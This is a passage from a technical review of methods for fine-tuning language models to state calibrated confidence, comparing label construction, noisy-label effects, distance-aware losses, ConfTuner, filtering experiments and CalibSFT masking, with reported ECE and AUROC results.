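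This explanation is an inference that Hager and colleagues didn't test, but it fits the other results well. Steyvers and colleagues wrote their labels as numbers with two decimals, which preserved the differences between raw scores, and found that conversion had no effect on AUROC. Conversion also made little difference for T5-base and Instruct-T5, whose raw shares would already have fallen into roughly the right levels. Sorting Llama-3B's raw shares into five levels with equal numbers of answers would test the explanation directly. If binning is the cause, this sorting should produce most of the AUROC gain without any answer key.

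### Why the questions must be new to the model

A map fitted to questions the model has already trained on reflects how well it remembers those questions. Suppose answers with perfect agreement are right 97% of the time on familiar questions and 80% of the time on new ones. Labels from the familiar questions would teach the model to state 97% confidence on new questions too. The *Probability calibration* page of scikit-learn's documentation likewise warns that a classifier's calibration map must be fitted to data separate from its training data.

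Hager and colleagues tested the effect of contamination with FLAN-T5, whose earlier training included examples from the calibration set. They also trained Instruct-T5 on similar material but left out all 15 tasks. Their method had a higher AUROC than a token-probability baseline on Instruct-T5 (0.751 compared with 0.667) but a slightly lower one on FLAN-T5 (0.873 compared with 0.892), where it did a little better without the conversion step. They suggest skipping that step when no unseen questions are available.

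The evidence for that advice is weak. Conversion lowered AUROC by only 0.01 for one model, and AUROC can't detect the most obvious danger, that the labels are all too high. Skipping the step doesn't remove that danger, because raw agreement is often overconfident. It is safer to write new questions or use ones published after the model's training data were collected. An old public benchmark is risky because developers of open models rarely know every question set in the pretraining data.

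Questions that are "held out" in this sense can still appear in the later fine-tuning. Hager and colleagues fit the map on 20,000 questions and then make training examples from the same questions. If 1,000 questions share a score, one question's outcome changes the label by at most 0.001, so this reuse does little harm. It could matter for rare scores, where a handful of answers determines the label. The final test still needs separate questions. Steyvers and colleagues describe their lookup as covering all questions in the dataset, which would include the test questions, but with so few scores the effect on their results should be tiny.

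### When the map moves to a new domain

The map from agreement scores to accuracy still holds in a new domain if the only change is that the samples disagree on more of the questions, because each lookup value describes accuracy at a given score. The map fails when accuracy at a given score differs in the new domain.

Question format alone can cause such a change. If a model guesses at random, its most common answer is right half the time with two options and 10% of the time with ten, whatever the agreement score.

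Steyvers and colleagues took the models they had trained on all three sets and tested them with questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). The table gives ECE before and after fine-tuning.

| New domain | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| LegalBench | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.34 → 0.08 |

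AUROC rose in all six cases, so the models' ranking transferred better than their calibration did. Both models were already well calibrated on TruthfulQA, so there was little room for improvement. Its questions also have only two options, while most MMLU-PRO questions have ten.

Training on a single dataset sometimes transferred poorly to other datasets. After training on TriviaQA alone, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.38 on GSM8K, compared with 0.04 after training on GSM8K. Its accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 21% to 6%, which must account for part of the higher ECE. But training on MMLU-PRO gave an ECE of 0.04 on TriviaQA, lower than the 0.08 from training on TriviaQA itself.

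Steyvers and colleagues got better results by adding a second task, in which the models compared two questions and picked the one they were more likely to answer correctly. The training labels for this task need no conversion, because they depend only on which question has the higher agreement score. Comparison training alone didn't improve GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence, but training on both tasks brought its ECE down to 0.13 on TruthfulQA and 0.15 on MetaMedQA and LegalBench. Llama's ECE fell to 0.05 on MetaMedQA and 0.03 on LegalBench, but stayed at 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

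If the new domain is known and has some graded questions, another option is to leave the model unchanged and convert the confidence it states. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) did this with isotonic regression. For one model, the ECE on seven question sets ranged from 0.01 to 0.38 before conversion and from 0.01 to 0.16 afterwards. This takes less work than fine-tuning again, but a program has to convert each number before the user sees it, and right and wrong answers that had the same stated confidence still can't be told apart.

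### Should a model state its agreement or its accuracy?

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, want models to state their agreement without conversion, so that their words are faithful to their internal uncertainty. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, it should sound 90% sure, even if such answers are right only 55% of the time. They think earlier training should make the answers correct, and confidence training should only make the model's existing uncertainty visible.

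One objection to calibration is that it ties confidence to error rates over a dataset, so a calibrated model can still misrepresent how uncertain it is about a particular answer. In the example table, scores of 0.6 and 0.8 both become 0.33, although the model is much more divided on the questions that scored 0.6.

One method samples ten answers per question and sets each answer's confidence to the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. With six samples of A, three of B and one of C, the confidence is 5/9 for A, 2/9 for B and 0 for C. The method then adds a phrase that matches the confidence, such as "likely" or "unlikely", to every sample and fine-tunes the model on the results. Training on all the samples, instead of only the most common answer, is meant to keep the model's distribution of answers unchanged.

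Eikema and colleagues trained three open models on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. They scored each reply by how close its expressed certainty D was to the model's agreement-based confidence C:

faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) averages this score within ten bins of C and then across the bins, which makes models with different spreads of confidence easier to compare. The binning also prevents a model that agrees with itself on most questions from scoring well just by always sounding certain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence.

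For OLMo2 13B, the largest model, training raised faithfulness from 0.52 to 0.78, while prompting the original model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. Faithfulness also rose on two other sets of factual questions, to 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points across the three sets. On PopQA, where the trained model was right about 22% of the time, more than half of its answers included the phrase "impossible" or "almost impossible".

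These results show that models can learn to state their agreement, but faithfulness isn't evidence of calibration. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that faithful wording can mislead users when the model is confidently wrong. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, stating agreement without conversion left an ECE of 0.31 on MMLU-PRO.

It is also unclear which internal uncertainty a model should be faithful to. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three estimates of internal confidence and found that faithfulness scores depended strongly on which one was used, with the lowest scores when the estimate came from agreement among samples.

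Agreement and the probability of being right suit different uses. Someone deciding whether to act on a medical answer needs the chance that it is right, and Eikema and colleagues accept that calibration is valuable where people need usable estimates of risk. Agreement is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the model would give a different answer if asked again, or to a developer studying what the model has learned. It can also be measured without an answer key, whereas checking correctness requires an outside source of truth, as *Position* (2026) points out. Most users will probably read "90% confident" as a 90% chance of being right, so a percentage shown to them should be agreement converted into that probability.

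A developer with few graded questions can train a model on agreement first and then on sampled accuracy. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, first trained models to predict agreement on more than 560,000 questions, without using the answer key. They then trained them on sampled accuracy for about 1,000 graded questions. This gave about 98% of the performance they got from grading all 560,000. On MMLU, which wasn't part of the training, it also worked better than training on graded questions alone. Their models predicted confidence before answering, through an extra output, so the method may not reduce grading as much for confidence that a model writes in its reply.

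## Writing the label as text, and what a model learns from noisy labels

A converted confidence such as 0.3274 has to be written as text before a model can train on it. The researcher chooses how finely to round it, whether to write it as a number or a phrase, and where in the reply to put it.

### From a number to tokens

Lin and colleagues round the confidence down to a whole percent, while Steyvers and colleagues write it with two decimals. The number of tokens in a label depends on the model. Llama 3.1 has a single token for "61", but Qwen2.5 writes "6" and "1" separately. Li and colleagues' ConfTuner method needs one token per confidence level, which is presumably why they trained Llama on a scale from 0 to 100 and Qwen on a scale from 0 to 9.

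Splitting a number into digits can change which number a model outputs. Suppose that for one kind of question, 40% of the labels are 95, 25% are 64, 20% are 61 and 15% are 67. A model that always picks the most likely token will output 95 if each number is a single token. If it generates one digit at a time, it will start with 6, because 60% of the labels do, and then pick 4, the most common second digit among those labels.

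Confidence labels can also be words instead of numbers. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on five words, each standing for a confidence range of width 0.2, and converted each word to the midpoint of its range. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than words like "low" and "high", so the model must have learned what the labels meant from the examples. The five levels had a better Brier score than percentages on Multiply-divide but a worse one on Multi-answer.

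*Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) takes the range for each phrase from a survey that asked people what probabilities they associate with it. "Chances are about even" covers 0.40 to 0.62, "almost certain" covers 0.87 to 0.99, and "certain" is only for 1.0. This makes the labels easier for users to interpret, but the ranges differ in width, so some phrases are much less precise than others.

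They also compared placing the phrase before, inside and after the answer. Calibration was best when it came after. They suspect that an earlier phrase influences which answer the model writes. Li and colleagues found a similar difference when they prompted their fine-tuned Llama model to state its confidence first. Its average ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.18, but the model had learned to state its confidence last, so the comparison favours stating confidence last.

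If a reasoning model's reply has 1,000 tokens of reasoning and two of confidence, the label makes up only 0.2% of the terms in the SFT loss. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, therefore give the confidence tokens extra weight when they train Qwen3-14B. Wang and colleagues average the loss separately over the reasoning and the confidence, then weight the two averages equally.

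The reasoning may also contain a confidence that contradicts the label. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the model reasons that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture, says it is about 85% sure, and repeats 85 after the answer. The new label is 66, so they change both numbers to 66. A judge model then checks whether the wording still suits the new number, because a reply that calls something "definitely true" shouldn't end with a confidence of 35.

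### How many levels to use

Rounding confidences to a few levels worsens calibration only slightly but can greatly reduce discrimination. If calibrated confidences are spread evenly over a range of width w, replacing them all with the midpoint adds w²/12 to the Brier score, which is only about 0.003 for five levels of width 0.2.

How much AUROC falls with five confidence levels depends on where the confidences lie. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.82. If they all lie between 0.8 and 1, every answer gets the top level and AUROC drops from 0.69 to 0.50. Five bins with equal counts would instead each be 0.04 wide and keep AUROC at 0.68.

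Equal counts also make the measured accuracy more reliable in bins that would otherwise hold few questions. Suppose 680 of 800 graded questions fall into the top fixed-width bin and 30 into each of the other four. At an accuracy of 0.5, the standard error in a bin of 30 is 0.09. With equal counts, each bin holds 160 questions and the standard error is 0.04. However, the bin boundaries then depend on the data. The lowest fifth of a strong model's answers might be right 70% of the time, and labeling them "very low confidence" would mislead users. Equal counts may also be impossible if the confidences come from ten samples, because hundreds of questions can share a score of 1.

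More levels reduce the rounding error but leave fewer graded questions per level, which increases the sampling error in each level's measured accuracy. The table below shows this trade-off for 800 graded questions with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, when each level's label is its measured accuracy. Both errors are average squared errors, so they add up to the increase in the Brier score.

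| Levels | Questions per level | Error from rounding | Error from measuring accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.0208 | 0.0005 | 0.0213 |
| 5 | 160 | 0.0033 | 0.0011 | 0.0044 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.0008 | 0.0021 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.0002 | 0.0042 | 0.0044 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.00001 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |

Under these assumptions, the best number of levels is about the cube root of the number of graded questions, which is nine levels for 800 questions and 27 for 20,000. Isotonic regression allows finer labels because it can pool neighbouring levels.

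There is little direct evidence on how many confidence levels to use. Li and colleagues trained Llama on both scales and got slightly better results with 0 to 100 than with 0 to 9 (ECE 0.041 against 0.061, AUROC 0.738 against 0.725). Coarse confidence is a bigger problem when someone needs an exact cutoff. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models as detectors of unsafe content and hallucinations, allowing only 1% false alarms in its strictest setting. The models' stated confidences clustered on too few values to set a cutoff precisely enough for that limit.

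### What SFT learns when labels disagree

Similar questions often get different labels, because the labels contain noise or because the questions differ in ways the model can't detect. Suppose the model can't tell a group of questions apart, so it gives each of them the same probability q_c of writing label c. If a share f_c of the group has label c, the average loss is

L = −Σ_c f_c ln q_c = −Σ_c f_c ln f_c + Σ_c f_c ln(f_c / q_c)

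The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if q_c = f_c for every label. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of labels in the group.

For example, suppose 60% of the examples in a group have the label 95 and 40% have the label 5. The average label is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 5 = 59. After ideal training, the model gives "95" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, for a loss of 0.67, so greedy decoding always produces 95. SFT doesn't train the model to write 59, because no example has that label. A model that gave 59 a probability of 0.98, and 95 and 5 a probability of 0.01 each, would have a loss of 4.6.

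If the answers in this group are right 59% of the time, always outputting 95% adds (0.95 − 0.59)², or 0.13, to the Brier score. Sampling the confidence adds more, 0.19, because the model would output 95% on a random 60% of the questions and 5% on the rest. Its confidence would average 59%, but the answers it labels 95% would still be right only 59% of the time.

Labels with two peaks are realistic, since the ten samples were either all right or all wrong on most questions in Cacioli's study. Small samples also push the most common label away from the average. If a model is right 80% of the time on every question in a group and the researcher draws three samples per question, 51% of the labels will be 100%, so the model learns to state 100%. With ten samples, the most common label is 80%.

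The average can still be computed from the model's output probabilities by multiplying each confidence by its probability and adding the results, which gives 59 in the example. *TRACT* (2025), a paper on judge models that give numeric scores, credits earlier work by Lukasik and colleagues with the general principle that picking the most likely output suits matching the label exactly, while the average minimizes squared error.

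Lin and colleagues tried this averaging with GPT-3, and it improved the Brier score only slightly. With percentages, the score went from 22.0 to 21.5 on Multi-answer and from 15.5 to 15.0 on Multiply-divide. With five levels, it went from 29.0 to 26.0 on Multi-answer and stayed at 12.7 on Multiply-divide. The gain may have been small because all questions in a sub-task shared a label, so similar questions seldom had conflicting labels. Averaging requires token probabilities, so it doesn't help a user who sees only the written reply.

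### Why models repeat the numbers they were trained on

The ordinary SFT loss does not account for numerical distance. If the label is 95, writing 94 is as wrong as writing 5. A number that never appears as a label therefore gains no probability when nearby numbers do, and each training example lowers its probability a little.

Lin and colleagues remark that their fine-tuned model seemed to output a number such as 96% only if that exact number had appeared in training. This matters when the test questions are easier than the training questions. When they trained on Multiply-divide, where labels above 50% were rare, the Brier score on Multi-answer was 36.3, compared with 22.0 after training on addition and subtraction. They attribute the difference partly to the shortage of high labels.

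Steyvers and colleagues add random noise to each label to avoid this. Ten samples allow only a few agreement scores, so without noise there would be only a few different labels. They add a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05, drawn evenly from that range. They then compared models trained with and without it:

| | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct confidence values stated on TriviaQA | 81 | 12 |
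| AUROC over all three question sets | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ECE over all three question sets | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The differences in AUROC and ECE are too small to be meaningful, as the derivation above predicts. If every question with a score of 0.8 gets a random label between 0.30 and 0.40, the best the model can do is spread its probability over that range. Which number it writes then depends on chance variation in training. The noise does little harm, since it adds less than 0.001 to the average squared error of the labels, but a model that states 81 different values isn't making finer distinctions than one that states 12. A user might wrongly assume that the difference between 0.33 and 0.36 is meaningful.

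### Random and systematic label errors

Random errors differ from question to question and average out to zero, while systematic errors push the labels of similar questions in the same direction. The table shows how each type affects the labels for a group of similar questions that the model answers correctly 70% of the time.

| Errors | Labels in the group | Most common label | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|
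| None | All 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Random and symmetric | 60 (a quarter), 70 (half), 80 (a quarter) | 70 | 70 |
| Random and lopsided | 100 (60%), 25 (40%) | 100 | 70 |
| Systematic | All 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Systematic, with symmetric random errors | 70 (a quarter), 80 (half), 90 (a quarter) | 80 | 80 |

Averaging over the output probabilities removes random errors, even lopsided ones. Other errors are systematic, such as raw agreement scores that are too high or a judge that tends to mark long answers wrong. The model learns these as if they were correct, so nothing in its output can reveal them. More training data doesn't help if the new labels come from the same process.

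A random error becomes systematic when many examples share it. Suppose only ten graded questions have an agreement score of 0.5, and seven of them happen to be right although the true rate is 50%. The lookup table then gives 0.70 to every question with that score, and the model learns to be 20 percentage points too confident on all of them. So a lookup value needs to be based on many more graded questions than a single question's label does.

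Wang and colleagues deliberately use noisy labels, which mix sampled accuracy with the answer's own outcome. They prove that these labels average to the true accuracy for each question, which therefore remains the best confidence under any proper scoring rule. But they train with the ordinary token loss, to which the proof doesn't apply. If a question has a sampled accuracy of 0.3, its right answers get a label of 0.65 and its wrong answers 0.15. A model that can't tell which answers are right would learn both labels and state 15%, because wrong answers are more common. Wang and colleagues use this training to prepare models for reinforcement learning, where a wide spread of confidences is useful, so the mismatch matters less than it would if training stopped after SFT.

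Another approach is to remove the noise before training. Xi and colleagues train a probe to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right, and use its prediction as the label. Labels based on sampled accuracy estimated the true accuracy better than the probe's labels did, but models trained on them were less calibrated. Xi and colleagues argue that sampled accuracy varies in ways the activations don't reflect, so the model can only memorize that part. A probe gives similar labels to answers with similar activations, which should bring the most common label close to the average. Xi and colleagues attribute the probe labels' advantage on Qwen3-14B mainly to how the probe ranks the training examples, so less noise may not be the main reason.

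With probe labels, Qwen3-14B's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other sets of factual questions. Giving all answers to the same question their average probe score lowered ECE on those other sets further, to 0.099.

### Losses that account for distance

Researchers who train models to predict numbers have changed the loss so that near misses cost less. *REAL* (2026) describes one method, regression-aware fine-tuning, that adds a squared error to the ordinary loss. With xᵢ for the value of number token i, qᵢ for its probability and y for the label, the squared error is

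(Σᵢ qᵢ xᵢ − y)²

*Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes a similar term, the number-token loss. Such losses seem well suited to confidence labels, but they don't solve the problem of the 60% labelled 95 and the 40% labelled 5. The squared error is smallest when the model's average is 59, and a model that reproduces the two labels in those proportions already has that average. The same model also minimizes the ordinary loss, so greedy decoding still writes 95.

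Another version of the number-token loss uses the average absolute distance from the label:

Σᵢ qᵢ |xᵢ − y|

This is smallest when the model always writes the median label, which is 95 here. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tested a number-token loss on predictions of household behavior, and the loss cut the error of predicted probabilities by 7% to 19% compared with SFT alone. The loss may therefore help with numbers in general, but the benchmark has no confidence labels.

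Averaging the squared distances does give the desired result:

Σᵢ qᵢ (xᵢ − y)²

This loss is smallest over the whole group when the model always writes 59. It differs from the regression-aware loss only in that it penalizes the model for each number it might write, not just for its average, so the model can't offset a 95 with a 5.

### Training on right-or-wrong outcomes

ConfTuner uses this last loss and replaces the estimated label with the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Li and colleagues call it the tokenized Brier score. Training has three steps:

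1. The model answers a question once, and a judge model or a program grades the answer.
2. At the position of the confidence, the method reads the model's scores for the tokens 0 to N and converts them into probabilities q₀ to q_N that sum to 1.
3. Training reduces the loss ℓ = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/N)², where y is the outcome.

If the model's chance of being right is p, applying the formula for the expected Brier score to each level gives

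E[ℓ] = p(1 − p) + Σᵢ qᵢ (i/N − p)²

The first term is fixed. The second is smallest when all the probability is on the level closest to p, which makes the most common confidence and the average the same. If answers of one kind are right 59% of the time, the expected losses are:

| What the model writes | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 59% every time | 0.242 |
| 95% every time | 0.372 |
| 95% with probability 0.6 and 5% with probability 0.4 | 0.436 |

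Right answers raise the confidence and wrong answers lower it until the two effects balance at 59%. The method still needs correct grades, because a judge that marks right answers wrong would lower the balance point.

The loss compares only the confidence tokens with each other, so it doesn't train the model to keep writing a confidence. For Llama, Li and colleagues added the ordinary SFT loss to keep its replies close to the original model's, which reduced Llama's ECE from 0.072 to 0.041. They trained Qwen and Ministral without it.

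### How ConfTuner compares with estimated labels

Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on it and four other datasets. They compared ConfTuner with SaySelf, whose labels come from clusters of sampled replies, and with LACIE, which trains a model to sound confident when right and unsure when wrong. The table shows ECE and AUROC averaged over the five datasets.

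| Method | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: AUROC | Ministral: ECE | Ministral: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| *SaySelf* | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| LACIE | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| ConfTuner | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

ConfTuner had the best averages for all three models. It used 2,000 graded answers and four minutes of training, while *SaySelf* used nine million sampled replies and two hours. Its effect on accuracy varied. Ministral's accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps, but rose by 5.4 on TruthfulQA.

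These results don't show that training on outcomes is better than training on well-made labels. *SaySelf* is the closest comparison to SFT on estimated labels, but its training examples never pair a wrong answer with low confidence. Li and colleagues didn't train a model on sampled accuracy or converted agreement for the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues reduced ECE to 0.04–0.08 on familiar kinds of question by using converted labels. ConfTuner's ECE on HotpotQA, its training set, was 0.04 for Llama, 0.10 for Ministral and 0.42 for Qwen.

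Qwen's result shows that a loss with the right minimum doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Wang and colleagues prove that when a model learns from the expected Brier score, training pushes on each confidence value in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. Their proof is for reinforcement learning, but ConfTuner's loss has the same form.

Suppose a model gives the label "95%" a probability of 0.99 and "30%" a probability of 0.01, and its answers are right 30% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.628, compared with 0.21 if it always wrote "30%". The tokenized Brier score therefore pushes up the score of the "30%" token by 0.01 × (0.628 − 0.21), or about 0.004. SFT on a "30%" label pushes it up by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, which is more than 200 times as strong. Optimizers that rescale their steps will narrow this gap. The gap can't fully explain Qwen's result, since Ministral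 was even more overconfident before training and improved much more.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes has the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of z − (c − z)², where z is the outcome and c the stated confidence. ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Doing SFT on estimated labels first improved both calibration and discrimination across five reinforcement learning methods. Estimated labels can therefore be useful even before training on outcomes, because they get the model to use the whole confidence scale.

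## Choosing which questions and answers to train on

SFT teaches a model the mix of labels in its training set, so leaving out some examples changes what the model learns even if every remaining label is correct. Suppose a hundred questions look alike to the model. The correct label is 90% for sixty of them and 20% for the other forty, for an average of 62%. If the researcher drops the forty because the model's answers to them are mostly wrong, the model learns to state 90% on all questions of this kind. It will be 28 percentage points too confident on average when users ask them.

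There is still a good reason to drop such questions. A training example usually contains an answer as well as a confidence, and SFT makes both more likely, so pairing a wrong answer with "20%" trains the model to give that wrong answer.

### A preregistered test of filtering

In April 2026, Cacioli tested a filter of this kind on Gemma 3 4B, having preregistered the plan and the criteria for success before any evaluation data existed. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The label was 5% if none of the ten answers were correct, 15% if one was, 25% if two were, and so on up to 90% for nine and 95% for ten. Each training example contained the most common answer and this label.

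The plan called for keeping only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't train on wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions:

| Correct answers out of ten | Label | All questions | Questions the filter kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 963 | 963 |
| 1 to 9 | 15% to 90% | 308 | 144 |
| 0 | 5% | 729 | 0 |

The filter didn't change any label, but 87% of the labels it kept were for 95% confidence and none were for 5%. The average label was at least 84%, while the untrained model was right on only 57% of the test questions.

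The filtered training failed, and the project should have stopped there under the preregistered rules. Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The table shows the results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions.

| | Before fine-tuning | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Answers with top confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

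Without the filter, the model stated 5% confidence on 494 questions and 95% on 498, as expected from greedy decoding when most labels have one of two values. Answers given 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time, and those given 5% were right 22.3% of the time. The model had therefore learned to separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its stated confidences were too extreme, with an ECE of about 0.18.

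The second result is exploratory because the change came after the planned version had failed. It also comes from a single training run on one small model. The paper's estimate of the gain in AUROC is 0.168 (95% interval 0.132 to 0.203), which doesn't match the 0.220 difference between the two scores. Both figures clearly show a gain, but its size needs replication.

Cacioli describes the method as compressing ten samples into one statement of confidence, at a loss of about 22.5%. That figure compares the method's AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for the ten samples themselves. But the 0.999 comes from using the test answer key to count correct answers, so it is nearly circular, and no model could be expected to match it. A fairer comparison is with signals that don't use the test answer key. The entropy of the untrained model's first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe on its activations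 reached 0.805.

Accuracy fell by about the same amount with and without the filter. The filtered data had no wrong answers, so training on wrong answers can't be the only cause. The labels describe the model before training, so they may no longer fit it after this loss of accuracy.

### The shuffled-label control

AUROC could have improved for reasons unrelated to the labels. Training changes both the format of the replies and the answers, and either change might make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. To test this, Cacioli trained another copy of the model on the same questions and answers but randomly shuffled the confidence labels. The training data still had the same number of 5% and 95% labels, but they carried no information about which questions the model could answer.

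Both copies fitted their training data about equally well, with a final loss of about 0.11, so the second must have memorized its meaningless labels. On new questions, its AUROC was 0.501, which is no better than chance. The labels therefore have to match their questions, and a wider mix of labels is not enough on its own. The control doesn't show what the model uses to predict the labels. It might recognize surface features of questions it usually gets wrong, without assessing its particular answer.

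The control is less convincing on MMLU, which was not in the training data. Accuracy there rose from 54.2% to 77.4% after training on the real labels, and AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. The model trained on shuffled labels had an accuracy of 56.1% and an AUROC of 0.523, but a program could extract an answer from only 66 of its 498 replies, compared with 470 for the model trained on real labels. Trivia questions are unlikely to have taught the model enough to gain 23 points on an academic test. A change in the format of its replies seems a more likely explanation, and Cacioli lists it as one of three.

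### Which answer to put beside the label

In the earlier example with ten samples, the model answered A six times, B three times and C once, and B was right. The researcher can put different answers into the training example, and each choice affects the model's future answers differently:

| Answers in the training data | Label that fits | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, A | Accuracy of most common answers with this agreement score | Strengthens the answer the model already prefers, right or wrong |
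| One of the ten samples, picked at random | Sampled accuracy, 0.3 | Roughly preserves the mix of answers over many questions |
| Each distinct answer once | Accuracy of answers with the same share of samples | Makes rare answers such as C more likely |
| Only the right answer, B | Accuracy of answers with the same share as B | Makes the right answer more likely |

Steyvers and colleagues use the most common answer. *Uncertainty Distillation* combines the approaches in the last two rows. It includes the right answer whenever the model produced it, and a setting limits the number of wrong answers added per question.

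*Uncertainty Distillation* reports what happens when this limit goes from zero to three:

| Wrong answers allowed per question | Instruct-T5: AUROC | Instruct-T5: accuracy | FLAN-T5: AUROC | FLAN-T5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 0.529 | 0.868 | 0.609 |
| 1 | 0.737 | 0.486 | 0.876 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.751 | 0.449 | 0.873 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 0.757 | 0.447 | 0.883 | 0.611 |

For Instruct-T5, allowing three wrong answers raised AUROC by 0.034 but lowered accuracy by eight percentage points. The drop makes sense because each answer appears once in the training data, however rarely the model gave it. If a question has one right and two wrong answers, two-thirds of its training examples contain a wrong answer. In the ten-sample example, C would make up a third of the training examples, though it was only a tenth of the samples.

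Accuracy was still higher than the 0.387 of the token-probability baseline, which used Instruct-T5 without fine-tuning it on these tasks. Training on right answers evidently improved the model's answers, and adding wrong ones reduced that gain. FLAN-T5 changed much less, perhaps because its earlier training had already included the questions. The paper recommends adding few wrong answers, partly because each one is an extra training example and so requires more computation. Its experiments on larger models used at most one per question.

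Instruct-T5 reached an AUROC of 0.723 when trained without any wrong answers, whereas Cacioli's filter brought Gemma down to chance, probably because the two methods left different labels in the data. *Uncertainty Distillation* keeps a right answer even if it appeared in only 5% of the samples, usually with a low confidence label. Cacioli's filter removed such questions because their most common answer was wrong. A training set without wrong answers can still contain low confidence labels if it keeps the questions that the model rarely gets right.

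### Training only on the confidence when the answer is wrong

A model can learn from a wrong answer's confidence label without learning the wrong answer. Let mₜ be 1 for the tokens that training should make more likely and 0 for the rest. The loss for one reply becomes

L = −Σₜ mₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

For a wrong reply, mₜ is 0 for the reasoning and the answer and 1 for the confidence. This is called masking. If the reply is "A, 15% confident" and A is wrong, training makes "15%" more likely after A but doesn't directly make A more likely. The wrong answer is still part of the input, so the model can learn to connect such answers with low confidence. Lin and colleagues achieved the same effect for both right and wrong answers by putting GPT-3's answer into the input and training only on the confidence.

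Wang and colleagues use masking in CalibSFT, the method they published in September 2026 to prepare reasoning models for reinforcement learning. They built the training set in five steps:

1. Qwen3-8B answered each of 36,915 mathematics questions 50 times, which gave about 1.85 million replies.
2. They computed each question's sampled accuracy from all 50 replies, then discarded replies that were unfinished or in the wrong format.
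3. They averaged the question's sampled accuracy with the reply's own outcome (1 or 0) to get its label.
4. They wrote this label into the reply in place of the model's original confidence.
5. They drew 349 replies for each of the 100 possible labels, for a total of 34,900.

In the second step, computing accuracy after discarding unfinished replies could make hard questions look easier, because unfinished replies are probably more common on those questions.

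The training loss covered the reasoning, answer and confidence of correct replies, but only the confidence of wrong replies. The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets of other questions, before any reinforcement learning.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before CalibSFT | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 |
| Mathematics, after CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 |
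| Other questions, before CalibSFT | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Other questions, after CalibSFT | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |

Accuracy hardly changed even though half of the training replies were wrong, which is encouraging. Comparing this result with Gemma's loss of 7.5 points can't isolate the effect of masking, because the studies used different models and questions, and Cacioli's learning rate was a hundred times higher. Masking also can't guarantee that answers stay the same, because a model uses the same weights to write its answer and its confidence.

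Calibration improved on both groups of questions, but discrimination improved only on mathematics and got worse on the other questions. Reinforcement learning made up for this. With a reward based on the Brier score, models that had gone through CalibSFT first reached an AUROC of 0.713 and an ECE of 0.182 on the other questions, compared with 0.694 and 0.312 for models that hadn't. Across five reinforcement learning methods and 16 question sets, starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of 80 cases.

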